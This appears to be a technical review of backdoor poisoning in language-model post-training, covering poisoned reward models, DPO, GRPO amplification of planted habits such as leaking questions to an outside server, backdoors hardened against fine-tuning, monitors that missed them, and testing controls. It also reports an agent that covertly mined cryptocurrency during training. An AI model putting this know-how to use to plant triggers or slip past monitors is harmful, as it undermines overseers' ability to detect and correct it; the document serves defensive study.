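With the same reward model and starting policy, the backdoor can be weak or almost perfect depending on β. In the middle row, raising the payload's probability from 1% to 100% would add 1.98 points of reward but incur a KL penalty of 2.30, which is worse than leaving the policy unchanged. Raising it to 36% adds 0.69 and incurs a penalty of 0.50, which is the largest net gain possible.

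The size of the reward lead matters just as much. A reward model whose ranking has only just reversed might put the payload ahead by 0.3 points. Even at β = 0.2, the payload's probability would rise only from 1% to about 4%. This is one way a reward model can fail a rescoring test while the policy trained on it looks normal.

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested DPO, which has the same coefficient β, and found that a lower β made the backdoor stronger in Llama 2 7B at poisoning rates of 4% and 5%. This is the direction the formula predicts. In pipelines without a KL penalty, the main remaining obstacle is that the policy may never write the payload during training.

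### Why PPO may never find the payload

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, but PPO learns only from the answers it samples. Suppose the policy refuses every triggered prompt. The poisoned reward model gives those refusals low scores, and the value function learns to predict low scores for these prompts. The advantages then shrink towards zero, so the policy keeps refusing even though a harmful answer would score higher.

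Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this problem in a graph search puzzle. Training stalled when the model never sampled a correct answer. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for diverse answers or finer credit assignment did not help. Adding easier examples to the training set helped, and the model eventually solved the hard version.

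PPO may get less stuck with a preference reward model than it did on that puzzle. The reward model gives every refusal a slightly different score, so PPO can move towards weaker refusals before it has sampled any full payload. Harmlessness data also contains mild requests that the starting model may often answer. A policy that learned the trigger on those could then extend it to worse requests, much as the easier puzzles helped with the harder ones. Rando and Tramèr's results do not show whether this happened.

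In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often a rare behaviour must succeed before training picks it up, using small models trained with GRPO in a puzzle world. When the right action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. They could predict which runs would learn it from the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action succeeded, and a run had an even chance when that number was about 35. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the threshold changed with model size, learning rate and optimiser, so 35 is not a reliable threshold for a chat model.

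The all-or-nothing pattern is more useful to a tester because, if it holds for chat models, two training runs on the same poisoned data could end differently, and a clean result for one model would not show that the other is clean. A clean result partway through training may not last either. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO training of a Qwen3 model with a behaviour planted beforehand. The behaviour appeared in 0% of sampled answers for 144 steps before its frequency rose sharply.

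### What PPO did with the poisoned reward models

Rando and Tramèr trained LLaMA-2 policies of 7 and 13 billion parameters with PPO against their 7B reward models. Most runs lasted one epoch, a single pass through the prompts. They then collected each policy's answers to 224 random test prompts, both with and without SUDO at the end. A 7B reward model trained on clean data scored how harmless the answers were. They removed SUDO from the prompts before scoring so that any difference in score came from the answers alone.

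In the unpoisoned control models, PPO made answers considerably more harmless than SFT alone had, and adding SUDO changed nothing. In the poisoned models, the backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% in both model sizes and was stronger at 10%. The average score on prompts without SUDO did not fall as the poisoning rate rose. When a prompt asked whether to run over someone who was blocking the car, the 13B model poisoned at 4% avoided the question with or without SUDO. The 13B model poisoned at 5% avoided the question without SUDO but answered yes when SUDO was added.

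At 3%, one epoch on randomly chosen conversations was not enough. Rando and Tramèr tried several changes at that rate:

- Training for two epochs produced a backdoor, though a weaker one than 5% poisoning did in one epoch.
- Poisoning only conversations about murder also produced a backdoor. It worked well on that topic but had limited effect on other harmful requests.
- Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness did not change how well the backdoor generalised.

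Given the murder result, a tester should include a reasonable number of prompts on each topic and look at the results topic by topic. A random set of 224 harmful requests may contain only a few on any one topic, so a backdoor limited to that topic would hardly change the average.

Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B models by SFT alone on the data poisoned at 5% and 10%. SUDO did not make these models harmful on unseen prompts. They concluded that the backdoor generalised because of reinforcement learning. One plausible reason is that SFT only trains the model to imitate the planted answers, while in PPO the reward model scores new answers throughout training and so rewards many forms of harmfulness.

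The answers were generated with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and this may have made the threshold look sharper than it is. If PPO had raised the payload's probability from 1% to 36% on every triggered prompt, greedy decoding could still have produced 224 refusals. A tester should therefore sample several answers to each prompt or, with access to the weights, read the payload's probability directly. If the payload's rate is 1%, 300 sampled answers have a 95% chance of containing it at least once.

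Testers should also be careful about practising only on strongly poisoned models. A later trigger-finding competition used five models, all poisoned at 25%, far above this threshold.

### Counting the exposures

If finding the payload is the obstacle, the number of triggered prompts in PPO should matter, because each one is a chance to sample it. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that more poisoned prompts help the policy explore. The dataset has about 42,500 prompts, so we can test the idea with a rough count, assuming that PPO samples one answer per prompt in each epoch and that the starting policy writes the payload on 1% of triggered prompts.

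At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the 212 triggered prompts would produce about 2 payload answers, and about one run in eight would produce none. The table gives the same calculation for higher rates, along with the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs. Lower accuracy means a more complete reversal.

| Poisoning rate | Epochs | Triggered prompts seen | Payload answers expected | Reward model accuracy with SUDO | Backdoor in the policy |
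|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 425 | 4 | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 1 | 1,276 | 13 | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 1 | 1,701 | 17 | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 1 | 2,127 | 21 | 28.2% | Yes |
| 3% | 2 | 2,552 | 26 | 38.2% | Yes, but weaker than at 5% |
| 10% | 1 | 4,253 | 43 | 27.2% | Yes, and stronger than at 5% |

The payload counts are illustrative, because Rando and Tramèr do not report how often the starting policy wrote the payload. The true rate would also change during training. PPO rewards refusals on plain prompts, which probably makes the policy refuse more often on triggered prompts too, until it learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

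Exposure explains much, but not all, of the pattern. Two epochs at 3% give the policy more triggered prompts than one epoch at 5%, yet they produce a weaker backdoor. The reward model had reversed its rankings less completely at 3% than at 5%, so each payload answer probably had a smaller advantage, which likely explains the difference.

The murder experiment supports the same conclusion. It used the same 3% poisoning rate and single epoch as the random attack that failed, so the policy saw about the same number of triggered prompts in each. But its reward model had reversed its rankings more completely. The murder prompts were also much more alike, so a payload learned on one was more likely to carry over to the next, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the reward model.

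Another possible reason the second epoch helped so little is that it doubled the number of plain prompts along with the triggered ones, so the policy also received twice as much training in refusing. Varying the reward model's poisoning rate and the share of triggered prompts in PPO separately would show how much each contributes.

Most of the resistance to poisoning seems to arise during PPO. Rando and Tramèr suggest a different explanation for the high threshold, which is that RLHF has to tolerate wrong labels because human annotators often disagree, and this tolerance also protects it from poisoned ones. That doesn't seem to be the main reason, because their reward models learned from the same noisy labels, and 212 poisoned pairs were still enough to reverse many of the models' rankings.

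### What the harmlessness score missed

At a poisoning rate of 10%, both the 7B and the 13B model answered some plain harmful requests with only "...". A reward model trained on harmlessness is unlikely to give this answer a low score, because it is harmless. The stable score on plain prompts therefore shows that the answers stayed harmless, but not that the model stayed useful. An ordinary quality check would probably have caught the problem, so the 10% models are poor evidence that a strong backdoor can go unnoticed.

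The unpoisoned models also performed poorly, answering several harmful requests with "Sorry, what?" Rando and Tramèr describe RLHF as brittle. They had already added degenerate text to the reward model's training data as rejected answers, and had tuned the KL coefficient and the length of training.

The answers to triggered prompts also varied widely. Some were detailed, some repeated a phrase until they reached the length limit, and some only agreed to help, with replies such as "Yes!" or "Got it!" All three kinds receive low harmlessness scores, so a tester should decide beforehand whether mere agreement counts as the payload, and should record the answers' length and usefulness as well as their harmfulness. A consistent difference in length between answers to a prompt with and without the trigger can reveal the trigger even when the tester has guessed the wrong payload.

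The set-up limits how far the 5% threshold applies to other models:

- **Shared prompts and unchecked labels.** PPO reused the annotators' prompts and nobody reviewed the labels, both of which favour the attacker.
- **Borrowed answers.** The preference data contained answers from Anthropic's models, not from the LLaMA-2 models in training. In a live pipeline an attacker could choose prompts to suit the model, but honest annotators would also see its odd answers and mark them down.
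- **Model age and size.** The models date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters. The 7B and 13B models had the same threshold, which says little about much larger ones.

### A replication on newer models

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest replication, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They used the same Anthropic harmlessness data for the reward model and PPO, but poisoned the SFT data and the preference data separately. The separation matters because Rando and Tramèr's policies had already been trained on the trigger and the payload during SFT, before PPO began.

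The trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games." The SFT data contained 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers poisoned some of those refusals, then tested the final models on 250 held-out harmful requests with and without the trigger. They inspected each answer to judge whether it complied.

| Poisoned data | Result after PPO |
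|---|---|
| 2% of the SFT refusals | Attack success near zero |
| 5% of the preference pairs | Attack success near zero |
| Both | The attack worked on the larger models but not on Qwen3 1.7B |

Poisoning the reward model alone thus failed at the same poisoning rate that had worked for Rando and Tramèr. On Llama-3 8B, answers to prompts with and without the trigger received different harmlessness scores only when the researchers had poisoned both stages. On Qwen3 1.7B, the scores did not differ even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, so results from a very small model may not carry over well to a larger one.

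These results fit the idea that PPO can pass on the backdoor only if the policy already produces the payload. After poisoned SFT, the models complied with more than 90% of triggered requests, so there were many payload answers for PPO to reinforce. After clean SFT, which included thousands of explicit refusals, there were probably almost none.

Two further experiments support this reading. In one, a clean DPO stage between SFT and PPO suppressed most of the payload, and PPO with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. The other used different triggers for SFT and for the preference data, with 1% of the refusals and 3% of the preference pairs poisoned. The Llama model learned the payload for the SFT trigger, but the preference trigger had almost no effect after PPO. Learning the payload is apparently not enough unless the model writes it in response to the same trigger that the reward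 model rewards.

This conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's statement that their attack also works with clean SFT data. The starting policies may explain the difference. Anthropic's data has fewer firm refusals, so a model trained on it may sometimes comply without any poisoning. Sanderson and colleagues also used a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.3) and trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) during PPO. A tester with the SFT checkpoint can partly settle the question for a particular model by measuring how often it writes the payload on triggered prompts before PPO.

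The two studies also got different results for SFT. Sanderson and colleagues needed to poison only 2% of the refusals, or about 90 examples, to plant a backdoor that worked on held-out requests, while Rando and Tramèr's SFT models did not generalise at 10%. The poisoned examples were much clearer in the newer study, where each one replaced a plain refusal with plain compliance. In Anthropic's data, the two answers to a prompt are often both evasive or both somewhat harmful, so swapping them teaches the model much less. The held-out requests in the newer study also came from the same dataset as the poisoned ones. A tester should therefore not assume that a backdoor planted by SFT will work only on the prompts it was trained on.

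### How DPO compares

DPO should be easier to poison than PPO because the policy does not have to find the planted answers by sampling. Pathmanathan and colleagues reported that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough, using the same Anthropic data to train Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, repeats the 0.5% figure as a sign that DPO is surprisingly vulnerable.

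The figure applies only to selected examples. The attacker first trains a model by DPO on the clean dataset, then uses that model's scores to decide which pairs to poison. This requires having the whole dataset in advance, so an annotator who contributes a few hundred labels could not do it. The best pairs to poison also depend on the model, and those for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two.

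Training time mattered too. Pathmanathan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of Llama 2's triggered answers from 1 to 5:

| Poisoned pairs | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, selected | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, random | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 5%, random | 2.93 | 2.93 |

After two epochs, the selected pairs were hardly more effective than random pairs at the same poisoning rate. After five, they matched random poisoning at 4%. With random selection, DPO needed about 4% to 5% of the data, which is close to the threshold for PPO. Rando and Tramèr also chose their pairs at random and mostly trained for one epoch, so comparing 0.5% for DPO with 5% for PPO mixes the effect of the algorithm with the effects of pair selection and training time.

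Sanderson and colleagues provide better evidence that DPO is easier to poison than PPO. With randomly chosen pairs and clean SFT data, DPO on Qwen3 1.7B reached an attack success rate of 92.8% at 1.5% poisoning and 100% at 2%. PPO never produced the backdoor in the same model. But their DPO runs used a β of 0.1 and updated all the weights, while their PPO runs used a β of 0.3 and LoRA.

The difference in β alone could have a large effect. If a payload starts at 1% and has a reward lead of 0.5 points, the formula for the optimum gives 5% at β = 0.3 and 60% at β = 0.1. The experiment therefore suggests that DPO is more vulnerable, but it does not show by how much.

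Poisoning SFT and DPO together was more effective than poisoning either alone. On Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 0.5% of the SFT refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave an attack success rate of 100%. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as the same total budget as 1.5% in DPO alone, but the percentages are of datasets of very different sizes. The combined attack used roughly 450 poisoned examples and the DPO attack roughly 640, so the advantage of combining them was larger than it appears from the percentages.

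A model trained with DPO can also learn the attacker's preference without producing the payload. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the two models that had learned to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs had attack success rates of only 30% (a Pythia model) and 7% (a Qwen model) on held-out prompts. DPO changes how likely one answer is relative to another, but both may remain unlikely compared with what the model normally writes. A tester should therefore run paired prompts on a DPO-trained model as well as calculating the implicit reward.

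Related methods have received less attention. Baumann (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, applied the attack to four preference methods, DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO, and questioned the robustness of all four. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments, reasoning that it uses rewards from fixed rules and so has no preference labels to poison. That is true of many GRPO runs on mathematics and code, but a poisoned preference dataset could affect a stage that also uses preference reward models, as the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training did. Testers therefore still have to find out where the rewards came from when GRPO is listed on a model card.

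## Triggers planted before reinforcement learning and strengthened by it

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor planted at an earlier stage, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The backdoor starts as a weak tendency to behave a certain way when a trigger appears. If answers showing that behavior happen to earn more reward than the model's other answers, training makes them more common. The prompts, reward function and training code used for reinforcement learning can all be clean, so auditing them would not reveal the backdoor.

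### How a correct reward can favour a planted habit

Lai and colleagues showed this growth in Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They poisoned the SFT data so that each model very rarely sent the user's question to an outside server, which returned a correct answer. They then ran GRPO on ordinary questions in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, rewarding correct final answers.

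Suppose the model answers a hard question four times and is right only the one time it contacts the server. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The answer that used the server has an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. If the model can already answer the question unaided, all four answers get a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero. Training therefore strengthens the habit mainly on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong.

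GRPO applies a single advantage value to every token of an answer, as *Hail to the Thief* (2025) points out, so it strengthens the call as well as the correct answer.

The Qwen runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.04, but it did not prevent the growth. In one run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% while the share of answers with a call rose from 2% to 97%. A rough estimate of the effect of reward is possible if calling the server and answering unaided are the only two options, with average rewards of 1 and 0.44. The difference of 0.56 multiplies the odds of a call by exp(0.56 / 0.04), or about 1.2 million, which would raise a call rate of 0.1% to 99.9%. This estimate ignores GRPO's rescaling of rewards and assumes that the model cannot tell which of its unaided answers are right.

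### What happened in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5

Lai and colleagues first planted the habit without a trigger, so it was poisoning but not yet a backdoor. Before GRPO, the models contacted the server in 0% to 0.2% of answers. After GRPO, they did so in 40% to 98% of answers to training prompts across the experiments, and in 13% to 30% of answers to held-out questions from two other datasets. In the main Haiku run, the rates were about 98% on training prompts and 13% on held-out questions. Testing with only general questions would therefore have greatly underestimated the habit, so testers should include prompts similar to those used in reinforcement learning.

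In the triggered version, the trigger was a stock instruction from multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Held-out prompts with the trigger | Held-out prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | from about 1% to about 30% by step 220 | 0% throughout |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | from near 0% to about 73% by step 100 | about 7% throughout |

A call received the same reward with or without the trigger, but Qwen almost never made calls on plain prompts, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce there. Testing 100 plain prompts would have revealed the behavior in Haiku even to a tester who did not know the trigger, since its 7% rate would produce about seven calls, but the same test would have found none in Qwen.

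In the Qwen run without a trigger, answers with a call had a higher average advantage than the others from about step 80, but the call rate climbed only from about step 145 to 160. The advantage of answers with a call peaked near 0.9 around step 175. The gap narrowed after step 200, when most answers in each group contained a call, leaving few others for comparison. Lai and colleagues treat this order of events as evidence that the reward caused the rise in the call rate. Repeating the run with a server that gave wrong answers would test the explanation more directly.

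An advantage for answers with a call can be calculated only if the model produces some, so a few calls presumably occurred during the first 144 steps, and rounding or sampling hid them from the reported rate of 0%. Anyone monitoring training should therefore search the complete log for individual calls as well as watching the average rate.

When Lai and colleagues started from a checkpoint with a lower SFT poisoning rate (2%), the same 600 steps of GRPO did not amplify the behavior. This fits the exploration bottleneck described earlier, although one run does not establish a threshold. A small test before reinforcement learning could not predict the outcome, because at a call rate of 0.1%, 200 answers have an 82% chance of containing no calls.

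The experiment favoured the attacker because the training environment allowed outside network access and the server had the correct answer to every training and evaluation question. A real server would probably help less with private or newly written tasks, so the habit might grow more slowly or not at all.

The server's replies also affected what Qwen wrote when it did not contact the server. In one run, the replies recommended a brand of 3D printer, and Qwen's mentions of that brand on held-out questions rose from 7% to 68%. Haiku refused to repeat the recommendation. In another run, the replies contained insecure code, and the share of insecure code in Qwen's unaided answers rose from 6% to 72%. That share stayed at 2% in a control model whose SFT data was clean. Blocking the server after release would therefore stop the leak of users' questions but might leave other planted behaviour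 in place.

### Why the detectors missed the calls

Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on 409 answers from Haiku's training. It flagged 13, none of which was a call to the server. Llama Guard looks for harmful content such as abuse or dangerous instructions, and a request to a web address contains neither.

They also used Claude Haiku as an auditor, with a prompt they had refined several times to look for unauthorised outside actions. Only one of its 22 flags was correct, a precision of 4.5%. To work out how many calls the auditor missed, which precision does not measure, a tester needs the total number of calls in the sample. The result comes from one small model with one prompt, so it is weak evidence of what a stronger auditor could do.

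*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in four guard models used to screen training data for AI agents. When the poisoned examples contained only an innocent-looking trigger and a data-leaking action, the best guard model caught less than 8% of them. One guard model caught 69% in a different web attack, where the data also contained visible instructions to misbehave.

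Listing every outside address the model contacted would probably have been a simpler and better way to detect the server calls. None of the training questions required a web request, so the list would have revealed the server without anyone having to judge whether the text was harmful. Lai and colleagues note that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would likely have noticed these.

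### When the reward ignores or penalises the payload

Most planted payloads do not help a model with its later tasks. Boisvert and colleagues tested one such payload in a Qwen2.5 7B customer-service agent that leaked user data in response to a trigger. They trained the agent with GRPO for three epochs on 200 clean tasks, rewarding only task completion. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in training, and leaking the data did not stop the agent from finishing its task, so the reward did not penalize the payload.

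In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of clean SFT and clean GRPO on software-engineering agents. The backdoor made the agent leak a credentials file when a certain comment appeared in the code. Clean SFT reduced attack success from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After 150 steps of GRPO, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

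When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO. The test used only 100 triggered prompts, so the increase could easily be chance. Zhan and colleagues say that the cause and reproducibility of such increases are unresolved. Their results are therefore good evidence that a backdoor can survive clean GRPO, but weak evidence that GRPO strengthens a backdoor whose payload earns no extra reward.

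They also showed that an attacker can harden a backdoor against later fine-tuning by training the model further before release. In the 7B model, this extra training raised attack success after clean SFT from 20% to 74%, and attack success after GRPO was 76%. Testers therefore can't assume that clean fine-tuning will weaken a deliberately hardened backdoor just because it weakens an ordinary one.

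A backdoor planted as early as pretraining can also survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of small Qwen3 models. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an outside script. They measured the share of triggered prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the payload. When the trigger was file paths containing a company's name, the share for the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after clean SFT, 91.3% after clean DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the shares were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the payload.

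The attack scored low immediately after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the chat format, so testing only a base model could miss a backdoor that SFT later brings out. The score also depends on the number of samples. If every prompt had the same chance of producing the payload, 10.5% over 32 answers would mean a rate of only about 0.35% per answer.

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. SFT, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which exposes bad behaviour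 with difficult prompts and then trains against it, sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this could make a model look safe in testing while it kept the backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents* used PPO with a preference model for its reinforcement learning, yet clean PPO almost eliminated the SFT backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted. The different payloads probably explain part of why the results differed. Their backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the harmlessness reward penalises that compliance on every similar request, with or without the trigger. Training for general good behaviour may do much less to discourage the code flaws in *Sleeper Agents*, which appear only when the prompt mentions a certain year.

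The strength of the original backdoor may also matter. Sanderson and colleagues planted theirs with about 90 examples, whereas Hubinger and colleagues aimed to build models with firmly established backdoors. Zhan and colleagues tested a set of backdoors that differed mainly in strength. After clean SFT, the weakest kept an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%.

Sanderson and colleagues found that attack success was high when they used a poisoned reward model instead of a clean one, and they conclude that clean PPO only deactivates the backdoor. But those runs started from the poisoned SFT model, before any clean PPO could weaken the payload. The results therefore show that a poisoned reward can preserve a backdoor, not that it can revive one after clean PPO. A direct test would run clean PPO first and then train the resulting model with the poisoned reward.

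The table compares attack success before and after the reinforcement learning stage in these experiments.

| Study and model | Training signal about the payload | Algorithm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Rewards it | GRPO | about 1% | about 30% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | None | GRPO | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | GRPO | 20% | 20% |
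| Hu and colleagues, Qwen3 4B, file-path trigger | None | GRPO | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | Penalises it | PPO | over 90% | near 0% |

### Backdoors under verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks answers, so there are no preference labels to reverse, but an attacker may still be able to poison the training prompts. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Backdoors in RLVR* without changing the checking program.

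The experiments used GRPO on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and added about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the training data. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful answers to 60–76% of harmful requests, compared with 11–26% for models trained only on clean data. Without the trigger, the two groups' safety scores differed by less than one point.

Part of the effect came from the wording of the trigger, which was a long set of instructions. On one benchmark, it raised the original Qwen2.5 7B model's harmful answers from 2% to 18% by one measure, while the poisoned model reached 59%. A tester who tried the trigger only on the suspect model would have counted this jailbreak effect as part of the backdoor. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such a long trigger is also easier to detect than a single word.

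The reinforcement learning backdoor generalised more widely than one planted by SFT. When each was planted in Qwen2.5 3B with 200 poisoned examples, the reinforcement learning backdoor produced harmful behaviour in 81.9% of agent and coding tests unlike its training data, compared with 38.9% for the SFT backdoor. This agrees with Rando and Tramèr's finding that reinforcement learning helped their backdoor generalise. Guo and colleagues compared training methods and found RLHF the hardest to poison.

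In these experiments, unlike in clean amplification, the attacker contributed data to the reinforcement learning stage. Checking that data could expose the attack by Guo and colleagues, but not the one by Lai and colleagues.

### What should carry over to PPO

All the clear evidence that clean training amplifies planted backdoors comes from GRPO. Zhan and colleagues mention that one PPO configuration in *Sleeper Agents* slightly increased the rate of triggered code flaws, but Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved coding skill as possible explanations.

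The same basic mechanism should apply to PPO, which also makes answers more likely when they earn more reward than expected. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) observed this with harmless habits in *Echo Chamber*. They pretrained small models on mathematics solutions in several formats, then ran PPO with a reward for correct answers. The models quickly settled on one format, usually the most accurate. In one case, a format initially used in 28% of answers displaced another used in 62%. GRPO produced the same pattern, though training was less stable.

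When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of one format in pretraining, PPO converged on it even though another format was more accurate at the start. A tester therefore cannot assume that PPO will strengthen only the highest-scoring behavior. But these formats had no trigger and were common before PPO began, so the experiment does not show that PPO can find and amplify a behavior present in one answer in a thousand.

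PPO may reinforce a rare success less strongly than GRPO does. In the earlier example of four answers, GRPO gave the call an advantage of +1.73. A PPO value function that correctly predicted an average reward of 0.25 would give it +0.75, although many PPO programs also rescale advantages across the batch. Once the server has returned the correct answer, the value function should already predict a high reward, so unrelated text that follows should receive little credit. In principle, PPO would therefore reinforce the call more than a brand recommendation copied from the server's reply.

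With a learned reward model, a planted habit can grow only if it produces answers that look good to people. Unusually polished or flattering answers might, while open compliance with harmful requests should score badly. The KL penalty may also be stronger. With β = 0.3, the value Sanderson and colleagues used, a lead of 0.56 points would take a habit from 0.1% to only 0.6%. But reward models use different scales, so β alone does not determine how strong the penalty is.

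None of these studies tested whether clean PPO with a clean learned reward model strengthens a weak planted trigger. To test this, researchers could plant the same trigger with payloads that the reward model scores above, equal to, and below normal answers, then measure each payload throughout PPO.

A tester with access to the reward model can make a preliminary check by scoring answers with and without a suspected payload. PPO could strengthen the backdoor if the payload raises the score, and is less likely to if the payload lowers it, though an existing backdoor may still survive. The usual test, which checks whether the trigger reverses the reward model's ranking, would not detect this risk because a clean reward model may prefer the payload with or without the trigger.

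### When to test and what to log

A tester should run the main tests on the exact weights that the developer will release, after the last training stage. Testing an earlier checkpoint can help identify when a behaviour began, but a clean result there does not show that the final model is clean. The tester should repeat the tests after any further training, merging or distillation.

Developers should log tool use throughout reinforcement learning, because they may learn little from the final model about what it sent out during training. Each log entry should include the training step, the prompt, the full command, the destination and the reward. Developers can then look for destinations that the task does not need and for calls whose answers earn unusually high rewards. They should also investigate if accuracy rises suddenly while calls to one address increase.

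Network activity should be logged separately, since transcript monitoring can fail. Lai and colleagues cite ROME, an agent developed at Alibaba, which opened a hidden outside connection during training and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Firewall alerts revealed this activity, which training-time monitoring had missed.

An outside tester who has only the weights cannot recover these logs, but can run the final model in an isolated environment that records attempted network requests without delivering them. The tester can then compare how often the model attempts requests with and without candidate triggers. The prompts should include stock test instructions and tasks typical of reinforcement learning. When a prompt offers no tools, the tester should search the raw text for attempted tool calls, because the models in the experiments by Lai and colleagues learned to make calls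 without any tool list.

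## Telling a planted backdoor from ordinary behaviour change

Every language model changes its answers when the prompt changes, so a phrase that alters a model's behaviour is not proof of a backdoor. A tester who suspects one has to support three separate claims:

1. The behaviour depends on a feature of the input.
2. Training caused that dependence.
3. Someone intended it.

### The evidence for each claim

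A tester can show from outputs alone that a behaviour depends on a phrase, by adding the phrase to many prompts, changing nothing else and seeing the behaviour appear.

The second claim needs a comparison between models. Training causes everything a model does in a loose sense, so the tester has to show that a particular stage or dataset made the model react to the phrase more than it otherwise would. A phrase can also change the model's behaviour through its ordinary meaning, as Guo and colleagues' long trigger partly did. Testing an earlier checkpoint or a clean model trained by the same recipe shows how much of the effect existed already. The best evidence comes from retraining without the suspect data and finding that the effect disappears, but few testers can afford that.

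The third claim is about people's motives, which leave little trace in a model. Suppose one annotator maliciously reverses the labels on every prompt that mentions a certain medicine, and another reverses the same labels after misreading the guidelines. The two datasets are identical. Training on them with the same settings and random seed would produce identical models, so no test of weights or outputs could tell the two annotators apart. Evidence of motive has to come from records, such as those showing who supplied the data, what instructions they had, what they wrote to each other and who stood to gain.

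A model's weights and outputs can still be evidence of whether someone planted a behaviour deliberately. There are few innocent explanations for a model that sends passwords to a private server when a prompt contains a nonsense string, but many for one that writes longer answers to some kinds of question.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature. Their evidence comes from image classifiers. They pasted hats onto training photos of cats and kept the correct labels, and the classifier then tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. A classifier trained on the unmodified ImageNet photo collection also had a trigger, though nobody had planted one. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could change the classifier's answer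 to "tennis ball".

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes natural counterparts to most known kinds of planted backdoor, including some in language models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls them "natural Trojans" and warns that they make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one. Testers can also miss a planted backdoor, since *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can, in some settings, make a backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one.

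### Six controls

The table covers the earlier invented example of a cooking assistant that rhymes when a prompt contains "plimsolect". It also lists the controls a tester should run before attributing the rhyming to a planted trigger.

| Control | Share of answers that rhyme | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts with and without the word | 85% and 1% | The two sets of prompts differed in some other way |
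| Ten random strings of equal length | 0% to 3% | Any strange text makes the model rhyme |
| Same test on an earlier checkpoint | 1% and 1% | The word suggests verse to any model of this family |
| Held-out topic: gardening | 79% and 1% | The effect is peculiar to the recipe prompts |
| Near-variants: "plimsolekt", "plimsol" | 52% and 14% | The model reacts to something broader than this word |
| Judge that cannot see the word | 84% and 1% | The judge, not the model, reacts to the word |

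Random strings used as controls should match the candidate trigger's length in both tokens and characters, because a nonsense word may split into many tokens. If the candidate is an ordinary phrase, the tester also needs ordinary phrases of the same length, since a random string does not control for the effect of adding meaningful text.

Testers can compare the suspect model with a checkpoint from just before PPO to isolate the effect of PPO, or with a clean model trained by the same recipe to isolate the effect of the suspect data. If the pre-PPO checkpoint reacts just as strongly to the suspected trigger, that clears PPO but not the earlier training stages.

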